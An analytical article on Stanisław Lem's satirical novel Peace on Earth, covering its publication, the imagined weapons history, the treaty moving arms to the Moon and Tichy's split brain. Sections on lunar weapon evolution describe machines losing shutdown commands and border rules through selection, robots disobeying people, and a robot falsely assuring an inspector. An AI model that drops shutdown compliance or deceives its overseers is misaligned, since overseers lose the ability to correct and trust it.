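# Stanisław Lem's novel Peace on Earth and its self-evolving weapons on the Moon

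## The book and the invented history of weapons behind it

*Peace on Earth* (in Polish *Pokój na Ziemi*) is a satirical science fiction novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. In the novel, the great powers rid the Earth of weapons by sending their arsenals and arms factories to the Moon, where machines continue developing weapons on their own and no state is allowed to see the results. People eventually begin to fear what the machines have developed, and an international body, the Lunar Agency, sends the astronaut Ijon Tichy to investigate.

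Lem (1921–2006) came from Lwów, then a Polish city and now Lviv in Ukraine. He was Jewish and survived the Nazi occupation under false papers, working as a car mechanic and welder. He later took a medical degree, and over four decades he published more than two dozen science fiction titles, the best known being *Solaris* (1961). SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* traces the Tichy stories, which Tichy narrates himself, to a 1954 collection. Mazurkiewicz (2008), in *Oryginalność zwielokrotniona*, a Polish study of how Lem reused his own earlier work, describes Tichy as a star traveller and teller of tall tales whose common sense clashes with the absurdities of the planets he visits. Tichy appears for the last time in *Peace on Earth*.

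### Publication

Reference works date the novel to 1985, 1986 or 1987, and each date has some basis. The text is dated May 1984. The Swedish house Brombergs published the first edition in 1985, and *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts*, an interview with Lem (Csicsery-Ronay, 1986), still listed the Polish original as unpublished in November 1986. Two German editions came out in 1986, *Frieden auf Erden* in the West and *Der Flop* in the East. The Polish edition has 1987 on its title page, but the publisher's note, reproduced in Author Wars' *Pokój na Ziemi*, gives June 1986 as the end of printing. That may be why SF Encyclopedia lists the book under 1986. Lem complained in the interview that Polish editions then took two to three years, so the gap between manuscript and Polish book was not unusual. The English translation, by Elinor Ford with Michael Kandel, appeared in 1994.

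Lem wrote Peace on Earth at a tense point in the nuclear arms race. In March 1983 US President Ronald Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to stop missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. Critics called it Star Wars. Csicsery-Ronay asked Lem why he had returned to novels with plots after years of writing reviews of imaginary books. Lem pointed to the growing antagonism between East and West, Star Wars and his own dilemmas as a Pole, but said this was only his hypothesis.

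One of those imaginary reviews supplied the novel's background. In *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century*, Lem (1983) pretended to have read a military history that would be published in 2105, and to be hiding its secrets in the safest place he could think of, science fiction. The essay came out in German in October 1983 and in English in 1986, in the collection *One Human Minute*. In chapter II of the novel, Tichy comes home to a fat envelope containing a very similar book by an author called Meslant. The text he reads is a condensed version of the essay, in places almost sentence for sentence, with some numbers changed. When the novel's English translation appeared, Kirkus Reviews (1994) presented it as an extension of the ideas about future weapons in *One Human Minute*.

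### Dear weapons and cheap brains

Lem begins the essay with an argument about reliability. Each new weapons system has more parts than the last, and the more parts a system has, the more likely it is to break down. He writes that if a system has a million elements and each fails one time in a million, a breakdown is certain. This is an overstatement. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent, and it passes 99.99 percent only after ten runs. But Lem is right that adding parts makes a breakdown more likely, and he adds that engineers normally find weak links through trial runs, which nobody can do with a system for fighting a world nuclear war. Speed makes the problem worse, since a system that makes decisions in a fraction of a second makes mistakes just as fast. A New York Times review of the collection, reprinted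 on Lem's official site, Lem.pl, identified this calculation as the essay's starting point.

Tichy's book has none of this. Meslant begins by arguing that as people in rich countries grow more comfortable, they become less willing to be shot at, while the price of weapons rises geometrically over the same years. Both texts use the warplane as their example.

| | Novel, chapter II | Essay |
|---|---|---|
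| Plane of the First World War | one car | one good car |
| Plane of the Second World War | twenty cars | thirty cars |
| Plane at the end of the century | "six hundred times more" | hundreds of millions of dollars, with a billion expected for aircraft of the year 2000 |
| What a superpower will be able to afford | 18 to 22 planes, on a forecast of seventy years | 20 to 25 new planes, on a forecast of eighty years |

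The novel's "six hundred times more" could mean six hundred times the price of a car or six hundred times the price of the plane's 1940s predecessor. If Lem meant the car, a plane at the end of the century costs thirty times as much as that predecessor. If he meant the predecessor, the plane costs as much as 12,000 cars. The second reading fits a geometric increase better, because the price rises by about 12 percent a year both from 1916 to 1942 and from 1942 to 2000. On the first reading, the rate halves after 1942. The second reading is also closer to the essay. If a car costs $10,000, 12,000 cars cost $120 million, while six hundred cost only $6 million.

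Lem's figure of 18 to 22 planes for the future air force is harder to check, because the number a state can buy is its budget divided by the price of a plane, and Lem gives a price curve but no budget. He roughly illustrates the rising price but only asserts the number of planes, and the mock precision of that number is part of the joke.

Meanwhile, computing becomes almost free. Genetic engineers breed a microbe that produces circuits, *Silicobacterium logicum wieneri*, named after Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. A handful of these circuits costs no more than a handful of barley. Lem writes that the "unhumanization" of armies begins when the falling cost of artificial intelligence crosses the rising cost of weapons. Unhumanization means removing people, first from fighting and later from designing and making weapons.

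The two curves give a general staff reason to change what it buys. Once guidance costs nothing, many small self-steering machines are a better use of the money than twenty aircraft. The crossing itself, taken literally, explains little, because a circuit was always cheaper than a bomber and a cheap circuit replaces only the pilot, who was never the main expense. Lem's armies are slow to see the advantage of small machines. Out of habit, their engineers first fit computers into conventional tanks and guns, much as the first car makers put engines into carriages.

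### Why the new weapons are small

The cost curves explain why machines replace soldiers, but not why the machines become small. Lem attributes that to the atom bomb, and draws a comparison with the meteorite that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The essay dates the impact to 65 million years ago (the novel says seventy million) and describes a dust cloud that stopped photosynthesis for at least four months. By his count, about three-quarters of a million insect species existed before the disaster and at least 700,000 shortly after it, while bacteria were unharmed. He concludes that the more destructive a force is, the smaller a thing must be to survive it. On an atomic battlefield, an army has to scatter, and so does each soldier in it, which a human being cannot do. Humanoid robots are no better, since a self-guided missile would find them at once.

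One catastrophe is weak evidence for a general rule. By Lem's own account, the large animals died mainly because the plants failed and the food chain broke, which weakens the comparison because weapons don't need food. His other reasons are better. Insects withstand radiation more easily than vertebrates do, and a nuclear strike on a cloud of tiny machines leaves holes that the remaining machines fill. In the novel, he adds that a warhead should not cost much more than its target, which makes it a poor weapon against tiny machines.

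A soldier the size of an insect can carry only an insect's brain, so Lem has to show that such a brain is enough. In the essay he describes a wasp that paralyses a cricket with her sting, digs a burrow, checks it for damp and ants, drags the cricket inside, lays an egg in it and flies off to begin again. She shows command of the situation, skill, care and enterprise, and he thinks a front-line soldier needs nothing more. Intelligence may be a handicap in battle, because an intelligent soldier wants to live, while a bee will sting and die for the hive. In the novel he notes that a bee manages with a nervous system 380,000 times smaller than a human brain. He says computer scientists wasted decades trying to imitate human thought when they should have started with artificial instinct.

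Lem argues this part well up to a point, though he gives no source for the claim that 97.8 percent of jobs require no intelligence. The wasp shows that very little nerve tissue can carry out a long task in the right order, but not that it could cope with an enemy who keeps changing the task. Lem concedes that evolution programmed the wasp only for her own work. An army that runs on instinct would need new instincts every time the opponent found an answer to the old ones, and something would have to design and test them quickly. Lem never puts it this way, but it is the best reason either text offers for what happens next.

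### Synsects and microarmies

The resulting weapon is the synsect, or synthetic insect. The flying kind is aircraft, pilot and missile in one tiny body. Others burrow into the ground before a nuclear blast and crawl out after it. Synsects fight as a microarmy, which, like a colony of bees, is effective only as a whole. Lem describes two opposite ways to build one.

A microarmy of the first type advances like a column of ants or a swarm of locusts. It carries its own programme and needs no contact with a command centre. Lem argues in the essay that a force dependent on orders from headquarters would stop working once nuclear strikes cut communications.

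The other type assembles itself at the target. Its elements set out thinly dispersed, approach from many directions and condense into a programmed whole only on arrival. Lem calls the principle "teletopism" in the novel and "telotropism" in the essay. His example is an atomic warhead that travels as a cloud. A satellite that can track a missile cannot pick out particles of uranium or plutonium drifting at very low density. The particles come together over a city or a factory and reach critical mass, the amount at which a chain reaction can sustain itself. The physics of this example is doubtful. A real bomb has to bring its material together in a tiny fraction of a second, or it blows itself apart with little effect, and Lem does not explain how a cloud would manage this. In the novel, a defender can counter the weapon by breaking into the cloud's communications and making it condense too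 early.

The old weapons fail against either type. The microscopic attackers get into gun barrels and engines, eat through the metal and set off the ammunition, and they are too small for a soldier to fight with a grenade. The armies also lose their means of telling friend from foe. A twentieth-century aircraft identified itself by answering a radio challenge with a password, but the new weapons recognise one another by methods borrowed from living things, such as matching antigen to antibody. They also hide as living things do, by passing for pollen or plant fluff.

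Lem calls this development "upside-down evolution" because weapons start large and become microscopic, whereas life began with microscopic forms and later produced larger ones.

### Machines take over design

According to Meslant, the microarmies arise in two stages. At first people still design and build them. Later, computer systems conceive the new divisions, test them in battle and mass-produce them without any human involvement. The whole lunar plot depends on this second step, but Lem argues for it less than for any other. He names it "sociointegrational degeneration" and describes it. Each soldier becomes smaller and simpler until it has the mind of an ant, while the army as a whole becomes as intricate as an ecosystem, with species that compete and species that live off one another. A general could not lead such an army, and the combined brains of a university could not even inspect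 it.

This is a fair argument for why humans cannot command the finished army, but it does not explain why they would also give up designing its weapons, or who decided that they should. The missing reasoning is in Lem's older books. Mazurkiewicz connects the novel with "Two Evolutions", a chapter of the treatise *Summa technologiae* (1964), in which Lem looked for laws that govern both living forms and human technology. If technology evolves under its own laws, human designers matter less than they think. Lem takes this for granted in the novel.

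The officers, out of work and fit for nothing else, form a terrorist underground. The state crushes it with miniature police modelled on the cockroach, whose abdominal hairs detect the slightest movement of air. In the essay, though not in the novel, Lem extends the same process to politics. Parties replace their expert advisers with computers, and politicians discover too late that they have become mouthpieces for the machines that prepare their information.

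### War that looks like weather

Weapons as small as dust that imitate natural objects leave no evidence of who sent them. Rain begins to dissolve roofs and power lines, and nobody can tell whether the cause is pollution or an enemy. The same doubt arises when cattle die of disease or a hurricane turns towards the coast. Lem remarks in the essay that the authorities could once catch a saboteur and question him, but synsects are mute. Governments can also stage a "natural" disaster on their own soil, clumsily enough that their citizens see through it and blame the neighbouring country. Military academies begin to teach "cryptocryptics", the secret study of the secret use of secret weapons that look like acts of nature.

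So peace becomes war in Lem's essay, because technology has removed the boundary between the natural and the artificial, and sincere people cannot tell the difference. Lem insists that this has nothing to do with the doublethink of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where a dictatorship makes people believe that the two are the same. With such weapons, people could not know whether they were under attack, but that does not prove that anyone is attacking. When disasters strike every country in the world, some people in the essay take this as a sign that the causes are natural, and others as a sign that every country is now secretly at war with every other.

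Nobody in this history chooses the outcome. Each side keeps spending because it fears the other will invent the next weapon first, and an offer to give up a weapon only convinces the other side that a newer one exists. Tichy then consults a mathematical model that shows why summit meetings are useless. The reader never sees the model, but its central idea is that if an agreement takes longer to negotiate than a new weapon takes to develop, the agreement is out of date on the day it is signed. Lem held this view outside fiction too. He told Csicsery-Ronay that the politicians and columnists debating Star Wars failed to see that no stage of an accelerating technology can be frozen.

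The comparison is an argument against treaties that ban particular weapons one at a time, but a weaker one against a treaty that covers all weapons, including those not yet invented. Lem breaks off the essay at this point, hinting that the powers will sign a new type of agreement at the end of the twenty-first century. In the novel, this becomes the Geneva Agreement, under which the weapons are moved to the Moon.

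## The treaty that moves the arms race to the Moon

The Geneva Agreement limits where states may develop weapons, but not which kinds. Most of its five main rules address a real difficulty in arms control.

### The terms

Under the agreement, states first give up their arsenals and arms factories on Earth, so nobody has the means for a surprise attack. Because the rule covers all weapons, diplomats don't have to count warheads or argue about what makes an aircraft a bomber.

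It then divides the Moon into national zones in proportion to each country's size, according to Speculiction's *Review of Peace on Earth by Stanislaw Lem* (2016). With a fixed formula, the powers don't have to argue over how much of the Moon each deserves. But land area is an odd measure of power. In 1984 the Soviet Union covered about 22.4 million square kilometres and the United States about 9.4 million, so the Soviet zone would have been 2.4 times as large as the American one. Japan had one of the world's biggest economies, but its zone would have been a twenty-fifth the size of the American one.

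People may not enter the zones. Automatic factories design and build the weapons, so there are no crews to bribe, no engineers who could defect and no soldiers who could die, but there is also nobody there to notice when something goes wrong.

Under the treaty, no state may observe what happens on the Moon, even in its own zone. A government knows that its machines are working on new weapons, but not which weapons or how good they are.

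Finally, a state can ship its weapons back to Earth if war threatens. This rule is supposed to preserve deterrence, since an aggressor would still have to expect retaliation. It also delays the weapons' use. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour, while the Apollo spacecraft took about three days to travel between the Earth and the Moon. Arms control experts have proposed a similar delay for real missiles, called de-alerting, in which warheads are stored separately so that a launch takes hours or days. But a general on Lem's Earth would be calling up an army he had never seen and might not know how to command. The transport system could also bring weapons to Earth that no state had requested.

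### Peace through ignorance

Kirkus Reviews describes the intended result as a "self-adjusting stalemate". If the machines in one zone get ahead, those in the others catch up, and no government on Earth has to react because none knows that the balance has shifted. Each state must assume that its rivals' weapons are about as good as its own.

A calculation with invented figures shows why this might keep the peace. Suppose a state values victory at 1, defeat at −10 and not attacking at 0. At even odds, an attack has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10, or −4.5, so the state does better not to attack. Attacking is the better choice only if the chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. A state that knows nothing about either side's weapons can't be that confident, but it could be if it secretly learned that its own were far ahead.

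Real arms control has relied on the opposite principle. IAI's *Peace in space is a fiction we can't afford* points out that reconnaissance satellites reinforced arms agreements and reduced the risk of surprise attack or misinterpretation. Both approaches address the same danger in the calculation, which comes from one side knowing more than the other. Satellites address it by informing both sides, while Lem's treaty keeps both ignorant. But mutual ignorance is much harder to maintain, since a single leak is enough to end it.

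The Lunar Agency's job is to prevent that leak. James Schellenberg, reviewing *Peace on Earth* in *Challenging Destiny*, explains that the Agency runs the operation that moved the weapons and also makes sure that no nation finds out how its own are progressing. In the essay, Lem had called it rational to preserve the balance of power under multinational supervision. In the novel, the multinational supervisor's main duty is to keep anyone from seeing how the weapons are developing.

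The Agency wants to see the Moon for itself, but Tichy explains in Lem's *Peace on Earth* that whoever first learned the state of the lunar weapons would gain immediate supremacy on Earth. The Agency therefore screens candidates of many nationalities for someone who will represent humanity and not spy for any country. Its scientists pose as admirers of Tichy's books while sensors in his armchair record how his muscles react to words like "moon" and "robot". They tell him as little as they can, because a candidate who refused the job would go home knowing its secrets.

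Tichy works out that the simplest way to keep the results secret would be to kill the pilot as soon as he had reported. He asks his colleagues whether the Agency would do it itself or hire someone. One of them, the mathematician Castor Cybbilkis, blames the equation, which contains no coefficient for ethics. Cybbilkis works in a branch of game theory, also known as "sadistics", that deals with conflicts fatal to everyone involved. Lem is mocking the strategists who calculated nuclear war in the same detached way, but the calculation in the scene is sound, because if peace depends on nobody knowing the results, anyone who knows them threatens it, however loyal he is.

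The Agency's own staff are a threat for the same reason, and according to TV Tropes' *Peace on Earth* page, nearly everyone there has a hidden agenda.

### Why ordinary arms talks come too late

According to Meslant, the powers accept the Geneva Agreement only because ordinary arms talks can't keep up with the weapons. Lem illustrates the problem in the essay with Greek fire, a burning liquid used in ancient and medieval warfare. He imagines the ancients debating a ban on it for so long that, by the time they agree, Berthold Schwarz has appeared with his gunpowder.

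Suppose, for illustration, that talks take six years and a new weapon appears after four. Diplomats start negotiating about weapon A in year 0, weapon B appears in year 4, and in year 6 the powers ban A, which they no longer need. If each new weapon then takes three-quarters as long to develop as the one before, the treaties fall further behind. Talks about B last from year 6 to year 12, while C, D and E appear in about years 7, 9 and 11. When the powers ban B, they already have three newer weapons, compared with one when they banned A.

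Faster talks reduce the problem but don't remove it. If a new weapon appears every ten years, and talks take two years and start at a random moment, there is still a one in five chance that the next weapon will arrive before the diplomats finish.

Something like this happened in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, which opened in November 1969. In June 1970, the United States began to deploy missiles carrying several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads, so both sides could keep adding warheads without breaking it.

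A treaty can avoid Lem's problem if it bans a purpose instead of a device. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans all biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin, in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. In 1973 the American scientists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published a method for transferring genes between organisms, which opened the way to germs that the negotiators could not have named. The convention already covered these germs because it does not rely on a list of forbidden ones.

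The convention is hard to enforce because it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after signing. A more up-to-date text would not have prevented this violation, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

Lem's invented history contains a better argument against this kind of treaty than the one about timing. Inspectors can enforce a ban based on a device's purpose only if they can recognise that purpose, and synsects can be mistaken for pollen or bad weather. The same problem applies to the Geneva Agreement, which bans weapons of every kind from Earth. No invention can make that rule out of date, but inspectors who can't tell a weapon from pollen could hardly certify that Earth was free of weapons.

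### The Moon in real law

When Lem finished the novel, both superpowers already belonged to a treaty on weapons and the Moon, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which conflicts with his fictional Geneva Agreement on nearly every point.

| Geneva Agreement | Outer Space Treaty |
|---|---|
| Each state has its own zone on the Moon. | No state may claim any part of the Moon (Article II). |
| Machines build and test weapons there. | States may not build military bases, test weapons or hold manoeuvres there (Article IV). |
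| Nobody may look, even at their own zone. | States must open their lunar stations and equipment to one another's representatives, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice (Article XII). |
| The Lunar Agency runs the scheme for everyone. | Each state is responsible for its own national activities in space (Article VI). |

The superpowers would have had to amend the real treaty, or withdraw from it with a year's notice, before they could carry out Lem's treaty.

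The Outer Space Treaty is also evidence against the claim that agreements always come too late. Governments signed it two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon, and its ban on lunar testing applies to every type of weapon, including those not yet invented. Agreement was easier because they had little to give up. The US Army had studied plans for a lunar base in 1959, but nobody had built one. In the essay, Lem has the rival powers build every weapon that technology allows because each expects the other to build it if they don't, whereas the real powers agreed to hold back, at least on the Moon.

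The treaty has gaps, however. Outside the Moon and other celestial bodies, it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and according to IAI, "peaceful" use of space never came to mean non-military use. The UN General Assembly's *UN moon treaty 34/68* of 1979 goes further by forbidding states to use the Moon to threaten the Earth. It came into force in July 1984, two months after the date on Lem's text, but neither superpower joined.

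Present-day writers on lunar law also doubt that trouble on the Moon would stay there. Moltz, in *Considering Lunar Governance in Historical Perspective*, expects hostile relations on the Moon to lead to conflicts elsewhere in space and possibly on Earth. Giannoni-Crystal (2025), in *The Legality of Defending National Activities on the Moon*, considers the lunar surface ripe for disputes because resources are concentrated, projects are poorly coordinated and the law is uncertain. She writes that space companies might hire private security forces and that governments will probably have to step in. The danger she describes comes from people arriving on the Moon with competing interests. Lem's treaty, by contrast, assumes that the powers can move their rivalry to the Moon and keep it there.

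### How the lunar weapons evolve

Each country starts a simulated evolution in its own zone and then leaves it alone. The roboticist Robin Murphy, in Robohub's *Peace on Earth (1987)* (2022), describes the lunar robots as improving through simulation and machine learning. In this kind of evolution, machines repeatedly propose designs, test them against opponents, and copy the winners with small changes, without any engineer having to understand why a design won.

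Good tests require good information about the enemy. Although the ban on looking still restrains governments, the machines in each zone start to spy on neighbouring zones and guard against spies from them, gaining more and more autonomy for both tasks. Local fighting breaks out, and both real and simulated combat now select the weapons.

This process preserves whatever helps a machine to win. According to the TV Tropes page, some of the lunar robots had been built to kill or disable people. When the zones began to fight each other, those models had no targets and were quickly displaced. Obedience to people doesn't help a machine win on the Moon either.

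An invented example shows how quickly machines can lose a rule against crossing a border, even if nobody orders them to cross it. Of 1,000 machines, 990 check before every move that they are still inside their own zone. The other ten have lost this check through a random copying error. Checking takes time, so in each round of tests 45 percent of the machines with the check win, compared with 55 percent of those without it. The factory scraps the losers and replaces them with copies of the winners. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of machines without the check to machines with it by 55/45, or about 1.22. Machines without the check make up half the population after 23 rounds and 99 percent after 46.

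Copying errors can erase a rule even if following it doesn't handicap the machines. Suppose each machine carries a command to shut down when Earth sends a signal, and each copying has a 1 percent chance of damaging that command. If Earth never sends the signal, the damaged machines do as well as the others. After 100 generations only about 37 percent still have a working command, and after 500 fewer than 1 percent do. A rule against leaving the Moon would be lost in the same way. Selection for winning lunar battles doesn't push the machines towards Earth, but it doesn't keep them away either.

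Designers could count a border crossing as a defeat, or store the shutdown command in a part that the factory never alters. But somebody would have to check from time to time that these precautions still worked, and the Geneva Agreement rules that out. A state might also prefer to omit the precautions, since a weapon that ignores borders is useful to its owner. TV Tropes notes that nobody can tell from Earth whether the machines have gone rogue or their makers programmed them to break the agreement.

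### Disarmament with the weapons kept

The powers give up their weapons but not the rivalry that made them want weapons. On Goodreads' *Peace on Earth* page, reader John Jr. compares them to someone who swears off drinking but keeps a bottle hidden in a bookshelf. He writes that they have "neither disarmed nor not disarmed". Publishers Weekly's *Peace on Earth* (1994) calls the scheme a kind of "super-detente", a reference to the easing of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s.

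Challenging Destiny's reviewer thinks the premise is probably absurd, both technologically and sociologically, and suspects that this is Lem's point. But most of the treaty's rules make sense on their own and become absurd only in combination, which makes the satire sharper. For instance, deterrence requires weapons that work, but the ban on observing them prevents anyone from finding out whether they do.

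The novel's title echoes *Pacem in terris*, the 1963 encyclical in which Pope John XXIII wrote that lasting peace depends on mutual trust and not on equal armaments. The powers in the novel don't trust each other, and they accept not knowing whether their armaments are equal.

This works for a while, and people on Earth grow rich. Tichy reports that illiteracy rises, most developed countries abolish compulsory schooling and everyone is bored. John Jr. concludes that a lack of conflict leads to stagnation in this novel, though the passage he quotes also gives automation as a cause.

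Then the fear comes back. Murphy writes that, as planned, nobody has heard from the robots after a couple of decades. People begin to wonder whether the machines have become peaceful, turned into a supreme intelligence that might want the Earth, or run out of things to shoot at on the Moon. The silence can't settle the question if it is equally likely whether the machines are harmless or hostile, so people fall back on whatever they already feared. Unlike in the old arms race, governments don't know what their own weapons can do, so each has reason to fear its own arsenal as well as its rivals'.

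Lem had hinted at this at the end of the essay, where he wrote that the new agreement would free the Earth from one technological trap and lead it into another. The Lunar Agency can calm people's fears only by finding out what is on the Moon, which the agreement was written to keep secret from everyone. It sends probes first, but none of them reports back.

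## Tichy's inspection of the Moon and what he brings back

The earlier expeditions failed because of a defence that turns an attack back on the attacker. TV Tropes lists it as the first trick Tichy meets on the Moon. If it works as described, armed probes were destroyed by their own weapons.

The novel (*Frieden auf Erden* in the German edition) opens with Tichy back on Earth after his inspection of the Moon, typing with his right hand because he has had to tie his left to his chair. Schellenberg notes that the book then alternates between flashbacks to the Moon and Tichy's troubles at home.

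### Remotes

Tichy takes the job although a Doctor Lopez puts his chances at one to 20.8, or less than 5 percent. He is to stay in orbit and explore through a remote, a robot body that he operates as if he were inside it. The remote is plastic and full of sensors but otherwise much like him. To disguise the mission, the Lunar Agency has named his craft LEM (also the author's surname) after the Apollo lander, which it doesn't resemble.

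The Agency has told Tichy that military robots treat every human as an enemy, which is one reason to send a remote-controlled machine in his place. A remote is also safer for the Earth because it never has to return. But Tichy still feels much of what happens to the remotes, since they send him heat and vibration as well as pictures.

On the surface, Tichy finds machines he can best describe as animals and, in the Russian zone, a fervently patriotic robot, although no Russian may set foot there. Another robot chats with him and assures him it doesn't want to fight anyone, then disables his remote and cuts it open. An inspector can learn little from such assurances, because a hostile machine can give them too.

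Hitzges (2003), in *Stanislaw Lem*, counts four failed attempts to find out what the weapons have become. According to Murphy's review on Robohub, Tichy eventually gives up on humanoid remotes and uses one that changes shape to get through the structures the robots have built. At one point it becomes a dachshund, which Murphy thinks a human operator could hardly steer. This remote is a swarm of tiny robots, a small microarmy of the Agency's own, so a disarmed Earth has had to develop the same kind of technology as the Moon in order to inspect it.

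### The landing and the injury

In chapter I Tichy mentions only one remote, and he warns that most of his memories are probably in the half of his brain that he can't reach. By his account, he loses nearly all contact with the remote but begins to feel a pain in his stomach, transmitted by radio, because the robots have dragged the remote out of its lander and are working on its belly. He could stop the pain by disconnecting a cable, but then he would lose his last link to the remote and wouldn't know where to look for it. He keeps mixing up the cables anyway and has mislaid the emergency manual. He loses his temper and lands, although Earth warns him that he won't come back in one piece.

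Tichy finishes his task, outwits the robots and is about to leave when he needs to urinate. His spacesuit has a container for this, but he feels too well brought up to use it in full sunlight in the middle of the Sea of Serenity. He walks to the only shadow in sight, behind a boulder, and enters an ultrasound field where robots are testing a new weapon. He feels a click inside his skull and a little dizziness, and climbs back into his craft. The field has performed what Lem calls a callotomy, cutting his corpus callosum, the bundle of some 200 million nerve fibres that connects the halves of the brain.

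Many summaries describe the accident as an attack. The Goodreads blurb mentions a "highly focused ray", Kirkus Reviews mentions a "tightly focused" one, and other summaries call the weapon a laser. Speculiction interprets the injury as a deliberate attempt to stop Tichy from telling anyone how to get at the arsenal. The Lem.pl synopsis, which calls it a "strange accident", is closer to the text.

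Even so, Tichy can't be sure what happened. He tells a doctor that the weapon is supposed to cut off the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, in every soldier of an attacking army, and that he happened to be standing sideways to it. The explanation came from staff at a centre he isn't allowed to name, who can hardly have seen the weapon themselves. He admits nobody knows how the ultrasound does it. The explanation also conflicts with physics, because sound needs something to travel through and the Moon has no air. Surgeons use focused ultrasound to destroy small targets in the brain without opening the skull, but they put water between the device and the head.

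The case for a deliberate attack is weaker still. Robots trying to silence Tichy could have killed him, and they could not have known that he would walk behind that boulder.

### Questioning the left hand

In real life, surgeons cut the corpus callosum in some people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading to the other half of the brain. In most people the left hemisphere produces speech and controls the right hand, so the Tichy who talks and types is the left hemisphere. The right hemisphere controls his left hand and foot. It can't speak, reads badly and understands nouns better than verbs. It gives him a black eye, kicks the corn on his foot and pinches blonde women on the bus.

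Tichy refers anyone who doubts him to a real book, *The Bisected Brain* (1970) by Michael Gazzaniga, and swears he hasn't invented Gazzaniga or the father to whom Gazzaniga dedicated it. In the 1960s Gazzaniga and Roger Sperry tested patients after this operation by flashing pictures to one side of their visual field, so briefly that only one hemisphere saw them. If the right hemisphere saw a spoon, the patient said he had seen nothing, but his left hand could find a spoon by touch.

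Scientists in New York give Tichy a similar test with a billiard ball, but the result in the German text is backwards. There, his right hand cannot find a ball that only his left hemisphere has seen. The left hemisphere controls the right hand, so his right hand should find the ball and his left hand should fail.

The novel also names John Eccles, a Nobel Prize-winning neurophysiologist who connected consciousness with the left hemisphere. As Tichy tells it, Eccles believes the right hemisphere doesn't think at all. Tichy objects that before his left side can pinch a woman, it must pick her out, make its way to her and squeeze in behind her. He compares this to a general staff's planning and concludes that somebody must be conscious of it. But the wasp in Lem's essay on weapons carries out a long task without intelligence.

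Tichy gets better evidence by talking to the right hemisphere. He has taught it sign language by touching his left palm with his right hand, and it answers with the fingers of his left hand. When he asks what it thinks of his conversation with Joshua McIntyre, a neurophysiologist in Melbourne, it calls Tichy an arsehole. When he asks about McIntyre, it gives the same answer. When Tichy remarks that consciousness isn't a cake, the left hand signs, unprompted, that it would like some cake. The right hemisphere has missed the argument but recognised a noun, which no wasp could do and which is hard to explain as a reflex.

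McIntyre says there are eighteen theories about how many selves a callotomy produces, each supported by experiments. He won't say whether Tichy is one person, two or a fraction, because the question is badly put. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had argued in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits such patients. McIntyre compares Tichy's brain to the letter Y, with the hemispheres as separate arms on a common stem. This may be why some feelings still cross over. When a woman slaps Tichy on the left cheek for something his left hand did, he is angry but also amused, without knowing why. Sperry and Gazzaniga saw something similar when they showed a nude to a patient's right hemisphere and she laughed but couldn't explain her laughter.

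Lem wrote that he had studied the professional literature at length and that this part of the novel was 80 percent science and 20 percent invention. The constant fighting is mostly invention. Some patients' hands work against each other after the operation, but this usually fades, and most patients show nothing odd in daily life that others would notice.

### The hunt for Tichy's memory

The Agency has arranged for Tichy to hand his report to a barber. He writes down the little he still knows. According to TV Tropes, his right hemisphere remembers how the mission ended and has been trying to tell him in Morse code, but he doesn't notice, even though he reads Morse fluently.

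In Melbourne, Tichy receives an unsigned letter from Mexico City. The typed note inside reads "he is from l. a.", and a pencilled message in the envelope tells him to burn it. Tichy notices that neither message contains an ordinary noun. The sender evidently wanted to warn his left hemisphere without the right one understanding, and Tichy concludes that McIntyre works for the Lunar Agency. Tichy and his old friend Professor Tarantoga begin exchanging notes while in the same room, using pronouns, participles and the most complicated syntax they can manage.

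Tichy also works out why the Agency is approaching him indirectly. If it asked officially, he could refuse, because the right hemisphere isn't a legal person and only he can consent to its being questioned. If McIntyre first won the right hemisphere's confidence, it might reveal everything in signs, and the speaking Tichy wouldn't know what it had said. Lem sets up this joke earlier with Professor Turteltaub, who wants to spare murderers the electric chair if they agree to a callotomy. A retired judge advises against it, because a court might have to convict one hemisphere and acquit the other, and the murderer would then be only 50 percent condemned to death.

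Every intelligence service wants the information that Tichy can't remember because of his injury, and he takes refuge in an asylum for millionaires. Culture.pl compares him to a hard drive whose code nobody can crack, and supposes that his enemies and employers let him live only for this reason. This is probably right, and it fits Tichy's suspicion before the mission that the Agency would want its pilot dead.

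Somebody tries to assassinate him, and the Agency makes use of the attempt. According to TV Tropes, some of his pursuers fear what he may have discovered, while others fear what he might say instead of the truth. The second fear is better founded, because nobody can check a report from the Moon without sending another inspector, and a false claim that one power's weapons were far ahead could cause as much panic as a true one. Real inspectorates reduce this danger by sending teams and keeping samples that a second laboratory can test. The Agency has only one witness, and the two halves of his brain have been disconnected.

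### Two minds or two superpowers

Lem denied that he set out to write political fiction and said he wanted to imagine two independent consciousnesses developing in one brain. The journalist Wojciech Orliński, in his 2007 book on Lem, connects the plot with Lem's worries about the politics of the time. Lem's comments to Csicsery-Ronay about Star Wars give this view some support. Lem's interest in the split brain is also weak evidence that the rest of the book isn't political, since the essay on weapons that supplied chapter II has no split brain in it.

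The critic Jerzy Jarzębski called his afterword to the novel "Planetary Callotomy", which links Tichy's split brain to the separation of the Earth and the Moon. People on Earth talk, sign treaties and believe they are in charge, much like Tichy's left hemisphere. The Moon is like his right hemisphere, which acts and remembers but can't report, and the treaty's ban on looking is like the cut between them. In both cases the knowledge exists, but the side that needs it can't reach it.

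Tichy's right hemisphere is also like the Moon in that investigating it is risky. He doesn't want McIntyre to talk to it, because it might become more independent with practice, and he doesn't want democracy introduced in his skull. He suspects that examining the hemisphere could change it. A similar thing happens with the Moon, where the attempt to find out whether the weapons threaten the Earth brings them to Earth.

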